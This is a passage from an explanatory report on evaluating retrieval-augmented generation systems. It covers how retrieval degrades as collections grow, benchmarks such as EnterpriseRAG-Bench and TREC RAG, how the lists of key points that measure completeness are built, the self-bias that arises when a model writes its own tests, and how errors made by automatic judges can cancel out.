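Dividing the same amount of text among more passages can improve completeness if the passages then come from more places. Zhu and colleagues compared five passages of 512 tokens, ten of 256 and twenty of 128, each totaling 2,560 tokens. For English financial questions that compare numbers, completeness was 63.33% with five passages, 68.67% with ten and 79.33% with twenty. For multi-hop questions, it fell slightly, from 79.03% with five passages to 76.00% with twenty. Each figure comes from only about 50 questions, so the small decline may be due to chance.

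### Searching half a million company documents

As a collection grows, more documents can outrank the one that answers a question and, if k stays the same, push it out of the prompt. Suppose one document in every 20,000 looks more relevant than the right one. In a collection of 20,000, about one document would rank above the right document, so the top ten would almost certainly include it. In a collection of 500,000, about 25 would rank above it, so the top ten would almost certainly miss it.

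Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the software company Onyx, measured this effect in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* on a simulated set of a company's internal files. They used language models to generate about 512,000 documents for an invented technology firm called Redwood Inference. More than half are chat threads, and the rest include emails, support tickets, meeting transcripts and wiki pages. To imitate the disorder of real files, they moved 8% of the documents to the wrong folders and added near-duplicates with altered facts.

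The next searches covered samples of 5,000, 16,000, 50,000 and 160,000 documents, as well as the full collection. The share of the needed documents that appeared in the top ten fell as the collection grew. This happened with both embeddings and BM25, a keyword method that ranks documents by how often they contain the question's words and gives rare words more weight. The average document also became more similar to its ten nearest neighbors, so the needed documents had closer competitors for the top ten.

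Sun and colleagues also wrote 500 questions, which they score in four ways:

- Correctness: whether the answer broadly agrees with the reference answer, with no conflicting facts or wrong quantities.
- Completeness: the share of facts in the reference answer that the system's answer states or implies.
- Document recall: the share of the needed documents that the system retrieved.
- Invalid extra documents: the number of retrieved documents that do not help to answer the question.

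The Ostrell answer would fail on correctness because of the fine. It would score 60% for completeness and 80% for document recall, with no invalid extra documents. The correctness judge allows additional detail, so the invented safety manager and the company history would probably not affect any of the four scores.

For some questions, completeness partly measures hallucination, because the list of facts includes a specific error to avoid. For example, one item requires that the answer not claim that a certain database runs inside the company's computing cluster, which a similar but wrong document would suggest.

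Sun and colleagues compared keyword search, embedding search and an agent. The agent was a language model that could take many steps and used command-line tools to look through the files. GPT-5.4 wrote and judged the answers for all three.

| Search method | Correctness | Completeness | Document recall | Invalid extra documents per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 68.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% | 9.0 |
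| Embedding search | 51.4% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 9.3 |
| Agent with shell tools | 60.6% | 61.1% | 55.8% | 2.0 |

Keyword search gave more correct answers, but the agent's answers contained more of the required facts, even though the agent retrieved fewer of the needed documents. Some of its facts may have come from other documents that repeated them, or GPT-5.4 may have made better use of a less cluttered prompt.

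The difference in invalid documents mostly reflects how Sun and colleagues set up the searches. Keyword and embedding search always returned ten documents, while the agent chose how many to return. Questions with a list of needed documents have about 1.6 on average, so even a perfect search that returned ten would include more than eight extras, though some of those might be helpful. A fairer comparison would let the keyword search return fewer than ten documents too.

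Embedding search did worst even on 125 questions that avoid the documents' own wording, where it should have had an advantage. Its document recall on these questions was 24.8%, compared with 43.2% for keyword search. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models, which are trained mostly on public text, handle project code names and internal acronyms poorly.

In a collection this large, a document that nobody intended as evidence may answer a question. Sun and colleagues therefore pooled the documents that the three systems retrieved, and had three automatic judges label each one required, valid (helpful but unnecessary) or invalid. They discarded questions whose lists of needed documents turned out to be wrong. The scoring software can repeat this check for a new system. If the judges decide that a newly found document is required, the software rewrites the reference answer and its list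 of facts, which changes what counts as complete. The public leaderboard keeps the original lists until the next release so its scores stay comparable.

Onyx's results page, *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), showed scores for commercial and open-source systems in June 2026. Onyx's own system came first with 72.4%, ahead of OpenClaw with 68.2% and OpenAI's File Search with 61.0%. Open WebUI came last with 24.9%. The chart's axis is labelled only "Score %", so how these figures relate to the four measures above is unclear. Onyx also designed the documents, the questions and the scoring. It checks other companies' results before listing them, which guards against inflated entries, but the test could still happen to suit Onyx's product.

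### Growing the collection while the questions stay the same

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, used the same documents and questions to measure how answers change with collection size. Their smallest collection had 1,144 documents, almost all of them either needed to answer the questions or similar enough that they could mislead the system. They then added the remaining documents in 27 steps. Qwen3.6-27B wrote all the answers, and for keyword and embedding search it used five passages. Each answer's score is its completeness if the judge considers it correct, and zero otherwise.

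| Documents in the collection | Keyword search (BM25) | Embedding search | File-searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7% | 58.1% | 77.4% |
| 6,980 | 70.1% | 51.0% | 69.9% |
| 42,587 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 58.9% |
| 131,876 | 55.2% | 36.0% | 50.9% |
| 511,959 | 50.5% | 29.9% | 30.7% |

The agent led on the smallest collections, but keyword search overtook it at about 10 million tokens of text and was 20 points ahead at full size. A developer who tested both on a few thousand files could therefore choose the wrong one for a large company. The agent also used 39 times as many tokens per question on the smallest collection.

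Part of the agent's decline came from its limit of 80 calls to the language model per question. On the full collection, it reached this limit on 31% of the questions. Its scores also fell on the questions it finished within the limit, so a higher limit would not have prevented the whole decline. A stronger model might do better, but Sun and colleagues' agent, which used GPT-5.4, also trailed keyword search on correctness at full collection size.

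Because an incorrect answer scores zero, these figures don't show whether the growing collection caused more omissions or more false statements. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest both, since both were more common when retrieval recall was lower. A model could instead respond that it can't find the answer. All three of Sun and colleagues' systems passed the 20 questions that the full collection can't answer. But when an answer exists and the search misses it, a near-duplicate with an old date or a changed figure may take its place, leaving the model with less evidence that anything is wrong.

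The kind of documents added also matters. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) expanded a collection of web documents from 100,000 to 1 million by adding long educational articles. One search agent's score fell from 77% to 69%, and the best agent's from 84% to 79%. An earlier study of the first agent had found no decline as the collection grew. The 2026 paper suggests that its long articles contained more accidental matches for the agents' search terms.

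Those articles mostly added competing passages, but a larger collection can also add passages that contain the answer. In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) enlarged the collections used to answer several sets of general-knowledge questions and found that answers improved, with diminishing gains. In many cases the improvement matched that from switching to a larger language model. They attribute it mainly to the search finding more passages that contained the answer, since the models used those passages about as well as before. General knowledge appears on many web pages, so adding pages gives the search more chances to find it. A company's fire-safety penalty may appear in only one file, in which case adding other files won't make it easier to find.

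### Facts spread over many documents

As questions need more documents, fully complete answers can become rare even while average completeness stays high. Suppose a search finds each needed document 80% of the time, independently of the others. On average, it finds 80% of the needed documents, whether a question needs one or six. But the chance of finding them all falls from 80% for one document to 0.8⁶, or 26%, for six.

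An omission can also produce a false statement. Two Ostrell factories, Brill and Corley, had safety violations, but a system that never retrieves the Corley report will probably answer "one" when asked how many did. RAGEval's judge would mark that key point Wrong, even though the model read every passage it was given correctly. Lists and comparisons have the same problem, because an incomplete list often implies that nothing else belongs on it.

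To test this, EnterpriseRAG-Bench includes questions whose answers are spread across several documents. The researchers had a language model write groups of 4 to 10 related documents, then removed the unnecessary ones, which left an average of 6.5 needed per question. The agent retrieved 59.0% of the needed documents, compared with 46.5% for keyword search and 33.4% for embedding search. But it answered only 35% of the questions correctly, while the other two methods each answered 40% correctly.

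There are only 20 of these questions, so 35% and 40% are seven and eight correct answers. But on the benchmark's 40 questions about particular projects, which need 4.2 documents on average, keyword search had the higher document recall, retrieving 65.5% of the needed documents compared with the agent's 43.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents are good at finding related files once they have reached a relevant one, but the two sets of questions together don't show that agents have a general advantage when facts are scattered.

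*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* also finds such questions difficult. Its questions link facts from documents, meeting transcripts, chat messages and code repositories, with 39,190 items to search. The best agent-based system averaged 32.96, and the researchers identify retrieval as the main bottleneck.

### Does better search coverage mean a more complete answer?

Search engines traditionally aim to rank relevant documents highly. But relevant passages can still be a poor basis for a RAG system's answer if they all contain the same fact. Suppose the search returns four reports of the blocked exits at Brill. All four are relevant to the employee's question, but they support only one of the five key points.

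Coverage measures take this repetition into account. The simplest is the share of key points that appear anywhere in the retrieved passages. Another, α-nDCG, usually gives a passage half as much credit for a fact that one earlier passage already contained, a quarter if two did, and so on. The four Brill reports would earn 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 points, while four passages with different facts would earn 4, before α-nDCG reduces the credit for passages further down the ranking.

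In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested whether these search measures predict how complete the answers will be. They combined 15 search set-ups with four ways of writing an answer. One set of 19 questions asked for detailed reports based on more than 10 million news articles, and another had 55 shorter questions, such as why trade-offs matter to a business. The table gives the question-by-question correlation between each search measure and the share of key points in the answer that had a suitable citation. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 none.

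| Answering method | Reports: coverage (α-nDCG) | Reports: relevance | Short questions: coverage (α-nDCG) | Short questions: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher, one search query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| GPT Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.33 | −0.02 | Not tested | Not tested |

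Coverage predicted the completeness of reports moderately well, while relevance barely predicted it. The difference was small for short questions, probably because one good document is often enough to answer them. Even the best correlation, 0.56, accounts for only about a third of the variation in completeness, so a coverage score can't replace checking the answers.

The advantage is less clear when choosing a search method. Samuel and colleagues also averaged each set-up's scores over all the questions and compared the averages. For reports written from a single query, relevance predicted completeness slightly better (0.85) than α-nDCG did (0.81). With Bullet List, coverage still predicted completeness better (0.46) than relevance did (0.17). These figures are uncertain because they compare only 15 set-ups.

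The first search also matters less to a system that can search again. LangGraph checks its results for gaps and generates new queries to fill them. The correlation between its average completeness and the search method's α-nDCG was only 0.29, so a test of the first search would not predict well how complete such a system's answers are.

### What a faithful answer can leave out

Deleting the false fine and the two invented claims would raise the Ostrell answer's faithfulness under Ragas to 100%, because the retrieved passages support everything that remains. The answer would still omit the shutdown at Corley. Neither faithfulness nor TRACe completeness can show that the search missed a fact.

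*Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the bank JPMorgan Chase. In one example, a user asks about a central bank's latest announcement. The answer might accurately summarize the policy statement and the main news story but omit the new economic forecasts, the press conference and the dissenting votes, even though they are all in the same collection. A company with millions of changing documents has no list of everything relevant to each question, so it can't calculate retrieval recall.

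Re:CAP looks for evidence of omissions without such a list. A language model first lists the topics in the system's answer and in the passages the system retrieved. It then writes five questions about topics that seem to be missing, and the same search method looks for documents that answer them. An automatic judge keeps the documents that add something new. The process repeats until it finds no new topics or reaches a limit.

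Raising k is often a poor substitute for searching with new questions, because the original question still determines the ranking. A press-conference transcript may share few words with that question and rank thousands of places down, but a question about the press conference could bring it to the top. On MuSiQue, Re:CAP found 90.1% of the needed documents after examining an average of 238 per question, while a search that combined keywords and embeddings found 77.2% in its top 500.

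The new documents often contained useful information. Joshi and colleagues had three human annotators compare 123 of them with the systems' original answers. Re:CAP had found these documents, but they were missing from the top 500 results of keyword search, embedding search and a combination of the two. By majority vote, the annotators judged that 78.9% of the documents contained a substantive, relevant fact that the answer lacked. A user may not want or need all of those facts, though.

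Re:CAP might still miss the Corley report. It groups similar items to keep its list of topics short, so "inspection findings at each factory" could count as covered once the search has found the reports for Ashby and Brill. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend a finer check when every item matters. The method also can't detect information missing from the collection. Joshi and colleagues recommend it for periodic checks on a sample of questions, because each question takes 250 to 500 calls to a language model and cost $0.59 to $2.05 in their public tests.

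Re:CAP's summary figures are less useful than the documents it finds. In two of the bank's live systems, it found at least some gaps for almost every question. A company could use the missing topics to improve its search, but it couldn't tell from a rate that is always near 100% whether the search had improved.

### Documents that contradict each other

A larger collection is more likely to contain documents that disagree, because some are out of date and others report different findings. Suppose Ostrell appealed and the regulator reduced the fine at Brill from £40,000 to £25,000. The collection would then contain both the original penalty notice and the appeal decision.

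Each of the three scores depends on how the evaluator treats the disagreement. If the reference answer still gives £40,000, RAGEval's judge will mark the current figure, £25,000, as Wrong. If someone has updated the reference answer, the judge will mark the old figure as Wrong, but Ragas can still count it faithful because the penalty notice supports it. LiveRAG's formula would also give the old figure full marks, since it uses the most favorable passage.

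The most useful reply would say that the regulator imposed a £40,000 fine and later reduced it to £25,000. A judge whose key point contains only one figure might mark this reply as correct, or as a contradiction because it gives two amounts. A judge checking for off-topic content might consider the original amount unnecessary. The evaluator can avoid these problems by writing a key point that gives both amounts in order, but only if they know about both documents.

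EnterpriseRAG-Bench has 20 questions that are each based on a document and a near-duplicate with changed facts. The answer must identify the current version, and it loses points against the list of facts if it gives only the outdated one. Keyword search led to correct answers on 90% of these questions, the agent on 80% and embedding search on 60%. Keyword search did better here than on the benchmark's basic questions (79.4%), so a recent model can answer correctly even when it receives contradictory documents. With only 20 questions, though, the gap between keyword search and the agent is only two answers.

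Evidence from medicine suggests that contradictions do some harm. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) asked five language models about medicines and gave them research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. They scored the answers by counting the words they shared with official patient leaflets. They report that scores fell by an average of 18.2% when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of those most similar to the question, but their results table implies a fall of about 12.6%.

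Most of even that smaller fall probably wasn't caused by contradiction. The least contradictory abstracts also produced lower scores than the most similar ones, and the most contradictory abstracts scored only about 3.5% below the least contradictory. Choosing abstracts by how much or how little they contradicted one another seems to have given the models less relevant text. Word overlap also doesn't measure whether the models stated outdated advice or left advice out.

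Contradictions can also affect which documents the search returns. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, had a language model write the opposites of nearly 3,000 facts and edit documents to support them. For instance, one edited document said that a child's white blood cell count often stays high after an infection, while the original said that it returns to normal. They added the edited documents to the collection and measured how many of the original and opposite facts the top 20 results covered. On average, coverage fell by about 15 points for keyword search and 18 for two embedding models. Part of this decline was unavoidable because the same 20 results had to cover nearly twice as many facts.

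The embedding models had particular trouble distinguishing the two versions. They scored the original document above the edited version in 56% and 52% of pairs, close to chance, while keyword search did so in 69%. Two passages about the same child and the same blood test get almost the same vector even if they reach opposite conclusions. The search may therefore return either one, and a model that receives only one of them can't report the disagreement.

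## Who decides what a complete answer must contain?

A completeness score depends on a list of required facts that someone has to write. The Ostrell list has five entries, but another writer could reasonably have listed four or eight from the same documents, and the same answer would then have scored differently.

### One fact or three?

Zhu and colleagues show GPT-4o several worked examples of turning a reference answer into key points. One example asks which company made the larger acquisition, Huaxia Entertainment in 2017 or Top Shopping Mall in 2018. Its three key points are that Huaxia's acquisition was larger, that it came to 120 million yuan, and that Top Shopping Mall's came to 50 million. The first point follows from the other two, so the list is partly redundant.

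A system that replies "Huaxia Entertainment" has answered the question, but it gets only one point out of three. The table shows how this reply and two others score with different lists. The last column uses the coverage formula from Wang and colleagues' training experiment, in which required points earn up to 80% of the score, and optional points earn up to the other 20% only if the answer covers every required point. The scoring assumes that the judge does not infer an unstated verdict from the amounts.

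| Reply | Three equal points | Verdict only | Verdict required, amounts optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict alone | 33% | 100% | 80% |
| Correct verdict and both amounts | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both amounts, no verdict | 67% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a question asks which of two companies is larger. If the verdict and each company's amount count equally, a reply that gives both amounts but never names the larger company scores twice as much as one that gives only the verdict. The question asked only for the verdict, which favors making it the sole required point. But a system that picks a company at random will be right half the time. Its expected completeness is 50% if only the verdict counts and 17% if all three points do, so requiring the amounts offers some protection against lucky guesses.

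Removing the amounts would also weaken the hallucination score. Suppose a system names Huaxia correctly but wrongly gives its acquisition as 210 million yuan. Key-point hallucination is 33% with all three points on the list, but zero with only the verdict, because the false amount then contradicts nothing on the list. Keeping the amounts as optional points lets an evaluator record the error without heavily penalizing a brief answer.

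Overlapping points can also count one mistake twice. If the system misreads 120 million as 20 million, it will probably name the wrong company as well. It then has one point right and two wrong, for a hallucination score of 67%, although it misread only one number. Zhu and colleagues' prompt similarly divides a question about which of two companies acted first. Numerical comparison and temporal sequence questions make up nearly 18% of DragonBall, so this double counting could affect a noticeable part of the total.

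### How finely to divide the facts

The original answer's completeness was 60% on the original list. K1 is the point that inspectors visited all three Ostrell factories. If K1 were split into one point per factory, the list would have seven points and the answer would include five of them, or 71%. If K1 stayed whole but K5 were split into one point for the faulty ventilation at Corley and one for the shutdown, the answer would include three of six points, or 50%.

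Splitting an item can also reverse the ranking of two answers. On the original five-item list, an answer that states only K1 and K2 scores 40%, and one that states only K3, K4 and K5 scores 60%. If K1 is split into three items, the first answer scores 57% and the second 43%.

A reference answer usually has three to five key points, so changing one label from omitted to correct raises completeness by 20 to 33 percentage points. These changes tend to average out over hundreds of questions, but the score for a single answer may depend on one debatable label. Adding key points helps only if a system can get one right without getting the others right. For example, listing a verdict separately from the figures that determine it makes the list longer but adds little information.

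Long key points cause a different problem, because the judge has to decide which details matter. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the question is how a company improved its community relations. Three of the four key points each combine a month, an activity and the activity's effects. Under the judge's instructions, an answer needs only the most important information in a point, so leaving out the month probably wouldn't lower the score. The fourth point, worth a quarter of the score, is that these measures improved community relations, which was already a premise of the question.

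Ardestani and colleagues found that people and language models often disagree about which details an answer must include. In one case, an answer gave the location of the town of Pittston but left out Luzerne County, which the reference fact included. The human annotators accepted the answer as a match, but the models rejected it. Making the county a separate, optional point would have resolved the disagreement before anyone judged the answer.

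### How the TREC evaluations build their lists

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has judged answers against lists of facts, called nuggets, since 2003. A nugget must be specific enough for an assessor to decide whether an answer contains it. Vital nuggets must appear in a good answer, while "okay" nuggets are worth including but not essential.

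Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated this method for TREC's 2024 RAG evaluation. Its 301 questions came from Bing search logs, and systems answered them in up to 400 words from a collection of 113 million passages. Nobody could read the whole collection, so the evaluators pooled passages that the search systems had ranked highly. The rest of the process had four steps:

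1. A language model or a NIST assessor judges whether each pooled passage is at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads the related passages in batches and updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, placing the most important first.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the software keeps the first 20.
4. GPT-4o compares the list with each answer and marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported.

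The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. A second score counts all nuggets equally. If the verdict about Huaxia is labelled "vital" and the amounts are labelled "okay", the one-line reply gets 100% on the main score and 33% on the second.

One question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. An assessor's edited list included a vital nugget that rulers sold slaves to European traders, and separate okay nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors. GPT-4o's sample answer included the vital nugget but none of the other three. Splitting these groups into three nuggets therefore lowers the answer's score when all nuggets count, but doesn't affect its vital score.

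The labels protect against trivial splitting only if they are right, and GPT-4o was less selective than the assessors. For the same 36 questions, it wrote an average of 18.2 nuggets per question and labeled 66% of them vital. The lists that assessors had edited averaged 14.1 nuggets, with 61% labeled vital. The edited lists therefore had about nine vital nuggets per question, so one label still changes the main score by around 12 points.

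### Do automatic and human lists agree?

An assessor took about two and a half hours per question to write a list by hand, and about one hour to edit GPT-4o's draft. To test whether the fully automatic method could replace this work, Pradeep and colleagues compared its rankings of 45 submissions with rankings in which people had written or edited the lists and matched them to the answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, 0 if they agree no more than chance, and −1 if one reverses the other.

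When each system's scores were averaged over the questions, the automatic ranking agreed closely with the one from edited lists (τ = 0.887 on the vital score). If there are no ties, this means the two rankings put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. Agreement with entirely human lists was lower, at 0.727, or about 86% of pairs. Part of the difference comes from sample size, since only 20 questions had entirely human lists. On 20 of the questions with edited lists, τ was 0.826. The rest may reflect anchoring, because an assessor who starts from GPT-4o's draft is likely to produce a similar list.

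Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, with average τ between 0.36 and 0.54. A method can overstate a system's completeness on one question and understate it on the next, and averaging hides both errors. Automatic nuggets are reasonable for ranking systems over dozens of questions, but not reliable enough to identify what a particular answer left out.

The lists seem to account for much of the disagreement. When GPT-4o matched answers to the assessors' edited lists instead of its own, average τ per question on the vital score rose from 0.490 to 0.662. Human time may therefore be better spent editing the lists than checking each match.

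The 2025 evaluation used longer questions, including one that covers athletes' pay, inclusion, business, equipment and training (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). Several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and two open models, wrote separate nugget lists, and GPT-4.1 merged them. NIST assessors then rewrote unclear nuggets, split complex ones and changed some of the importance labels.

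The table below shows how much this editing affected the published vital scores of four of the 76 submissions, averaged over 22 questions. In both columns, NIST assessors judged which passages were relevant and GPT-4.1 matched nuggets to answers, so the main difference is whether assessors had edited the list.

| Submission | Machine-written list | Edited list |
|---|---|---|
| r_2method_ag_gpt41 | 55% (1st) | 47% (joint 7th) |
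| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 53% (joint 3rd) | 50% (joint 1st) |
| no-decomp | 52% (joint 8th) | 50% (joint 1st) |
| Kun-Third | 49% (17th) | 48% (joint 4th) |

Kun-Third's score barely changed, but it rose 13 places because the scores of most systems above it fell further. Both lists clearly separate strong systems from weak ones, but the leading systems are only a few points apart, and 22 questions are too few to rank them reliably.

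Upadhyay and colleagues also report a score that depends less on how finely the facts are divided. They break each question into topics, such as athletes' pay or business influence, and assign every nugget to one. A topic counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets, so a topic with ten nuggets counts no more than a topic with one. However, a single fact can cover a whole topic. When assessors did both the editing and the matching, Kun-Third covered 70% of the topics but stated only 39% of the vital nuggets. In the Ostrell case, the Ashby result alone would cover the topic "inspection findings", so the score would not show that the answer omitted the shutdown at Corley.

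### Reference answers written by a model

GPT-4o, the top scorer in the nine-model comparison, also generated DragonBall's documents, questions, reference answers and key points. This might give it an advantage if its answers favor the same facts as its key points, if it processes text in its own style more accurately, if the questions are of a kind it answers well, or if it repeats its own mistakes. For example, J. Gonzalez bends the law four times in the reference answer, although three is a reasonable count. If GPT-4o answers four again when tested, it gets credit for matching its own earlier count, while a model that answers three gets a Wrong.

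In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much seven models gained from being tested on questions they had written themselves, in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven, both on a test the model had written and on one written by people. The difference between the two results is the model's self-bias. It averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, so writing the test gave a model an advantage of about 10% and 6% of the average model's score.

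They then changed one part of the test at a time to separate three causes. Wrong answers in the answer key accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of questions accounted for 18% and 11%, respectively, and writing style accounted for the rest.

A 6% advantage on DragonBall's English questions would be about 3.7 points of completeness, which is more than GPT-4o's 1.0-point lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo and slightly less than its 4.0-point lead over Qwen2-7B, the best open model. The real advantage may be smaller, because human annotators gave about 95% of DragonBall's reference answers high marks, which leaves less room for errors in them. On the other hand, Yuan and colleagues' questions each had a single correct answer, so their experiment couldn't measure bias in choosing which facts a long answer should contain.

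*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translated all the texts into English and scored the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. When an independent program scored the translations, the advantage from writing the texts was smaller, between 0.09 and 0.24 of a place in a ranking of three models. The bias was strongest in languages with little training data, where models write repetitively, so it may be weaker for DragonBall's English and Chinese.

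Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) ran the closest test for RAG in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* They had GPT-4o write 100 questions and reference answers for each of four document collections that already had human-checked questions and answers. When they varied only the search settings, the systems ranked similarly on both sets, with an average τ of 0.84 for BLEU and 0.67 for ROUGE-L. When they varied the language model, the rankings often disagreed and were partly reversed for some measures.

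van Elburg and colleagues suggest two explanations: GPT-4o's questions were more specific than those of real users, and its style may have favored certain models. They compared only four search settings and five models, so each τ is imprecise. Still, their results give more reason to trust DragonBall's finding that passing more passages helps than its ranking of nine language models.

Research on search engines gives mixed results on whether using a language model to create or score a test favors systems based on language models. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) and *SynDL* (2024) found little or no advantage for systems built on the same model that created the test. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that search systems based on language models received higher scores when a language model judged relevance. These experiments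 concern which passages are relevant, not which facts an answer must include.

Rescoring the nine models' answers with key points written by people or unrelated models would show whether GPT-4o's choice of facts had helped it. Detecting any advantage from the style of the documents or the choice of questions would require another model to write new documents and questions from the same configurations, which already fix the facts.

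Combining several models can reduce the bias. Yuan and colleagues had models rephrase each other's questions and correct each other's answer keys, then gave more weight to the tests that agreed best with the combined result. The average correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. TREC's merged lists in 2025 use a similar idea, although GPT-4.1 did the merging. The six submissions with GPT-4.1 in their names did not consistently fall in the rankings when assessors edited the lists. Of the three that ranked highest, one fell from first to joint seventh, one fell from joint third to joint fourth, and one rose from joint eighth to third.

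Some RAG systems now write their own nugget lists. Crucible, the system in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), writes its list before it answers and uses it to avoid repetition. Crucible stated more of the required nuggets than GINGER, an earlier system of this kind. Planning an answer around facts is a sensible way to make it more complete. But if a system and an evaluator use the same model to choose the facts, the system can also score well by predicting the evaluator's choices.

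### Correct facts that are missing from the list

Suppose a maintenance log shows that Corley's paint line reopened in November 2025. The employee asked what happened as a result of the inspections, so the reopening belongs in a good answer, but it isn't one of the five key points. Including it wouldn't affect the answer's RAGEval scores, but would count against its precision in RAGChecker because the reference answer doesn't contain it.

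Pooling makes such gaps likely because a fact can enter the list only if some system found a passage containing it. If every system had missed the Corley inspection report, K5 would not be on the list, and the original answer would score three out of four (75%) instead of 60%. DragonBall is less prone to this problem because its key points come from the facts used to write the documents, whether or not any system retrieves them.

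The main argument for letting the list grow is fairness to new systems, which would get no credit under a fixed list for finding evidence that earlier systems had missed. An answer that states K1, K2, K3 and the reopening scores 60% on the old list, the same as the original answer. If the reopening is added as a sixth point, the new answer scores 67% and the original answer scores 50%.

But a list that accepts every correct addition rewards long answers. Suppose a system states K1, K2 and K3 along with ten minor facts about the new fire doors at Brill. If all ten became required points, it would score 13 out of 15, or 87%, while an answer that stated only the original five points would fall from 100% to 33%. Someone therefore has to decide whether the user needs each new fact, as well as whether it is true. If the fire-door facts were added as optional, the first answer would score 60% on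 the required points and the second would score 100%.

If the list changes, old and new scores also can't be compared unless the evaluator rescores the old answers. Samuel and colleagues note that judgments of generated answers are harder to reuse than judgments of documents, so each change creates more work. Automatic matching makes rescoring practical. In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues could automatically score every submission on all 301 questions, while the assessors had time for 45 submissions on 56 questions.

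A practical compromise is to collect proposed additions, have a person label each one required or optional, and release them together in a new version of the test. EnterpriseRAG-Bench similarly holds corrections to its public leaderboard until the next release. If the evaluator has kept the earlier systems' answers, scoring them on both versions would show how much of a new system's lead comes from the longer list.

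## How far can automatic judges be trusted?

Even with an agreed list of key points, the scores depend on how accurately a language model labels each one. Zhu and colleagues checked their judge on 210 questions, five for each question type in each field and language. All the answers came from one model, Baichuan-2-7B. Three annotators labeled every key point, and the researchers used the majority label. They then calculated the three scores from these human labels and again from the judge's labels.

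A chart in the March 2025 version of the paper gives these gaps between the two sets of scores, in percentage points:

| Score | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +3.85 | −1.72 |
| Key-point hallucination | −1.42 | +2.97 |
| Key-point irrelevance | −2.43 | −1.25 |

The paper doesn't explain whether a plus sign means that the judge's score was higher or lower. Its text gives an overall difference of 1.67% without showing the calculation, but the six gaps average 2.27 points when their signs are ignored. The largest gap is nearly four times GPT-4o's one-point lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo in English completeness. That lead could still be real if the judge scores both models' answers the same way, but a check on one model's answers can't show whether it does.

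Zhu and colleagues also report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7686 among the three annotators. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. The value shows that people could apply the labels fairly consistently, but it doesn't measure how well the judge agreed with them.

The gaps in the averages give only a minimum for how often the judge and the annotators disagreed on individual labels. In English, they must have disagreed on at least 3.85% of the key points, counting each question equally. The true share could be much higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

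### How errors cancel

Suppose people label 100 key points for system A and find 60 correct, 20 contradicted and 20 omitted. The judge recognizes all the correct ones, but it mislabels ten omissions as contradictions and ten contradictions as omissions:

| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: contradicted | Judge: omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicted | 0 | 10 | 10 |
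| Omitted | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Judge's total | 60 | 20 | 20 |

The totals are exactly right, although a fifth of the labels are wrong. An engineer who used the labels to find false statements would miss half of them, and half of the points labelled false would be omissions.

This judge does no better than chance at telling contradictions from omissions. Its totals are right only because system A has equal numbers of each. System B is more cautious, with 40 key points correct, 10 contradicted and 50 omitted. If the judge again mislabels half of each kind as the other, it will report 30 of each, tripling B's hallucination score.

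Now suppose the errors are one-sided: the judge labels half of all omissions as contradictions but never makes the opposite mistake. The table gives the percentages of key points labeled correct, contradicted and omitted:

| Labels | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 / 20 / 20 | 40 / 10 / 50 |
| Judge with errors in both directions | 60 / 20 / 20 | 40 / 30 / 30 |
| Judge with one-sided errors | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40 / 35 / 25 |

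With the one-sided judge, A's hallucination score rises from 20% to 30% and B's from 10% to 35%. B contradicts half as many key points as A but now appears to hallucinate more. This judge labels 90 of A's key points correctly, compared with 80 for the first judge, yet its hallucination score for A is less accurate.

Totals can also match by coincidence in real data. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a language model and a person each sorted 521 fields from bibliographic references into three categories. The model put 98 fields in one category and the person put 97 in it, but the two groups had only 69 fields in common.

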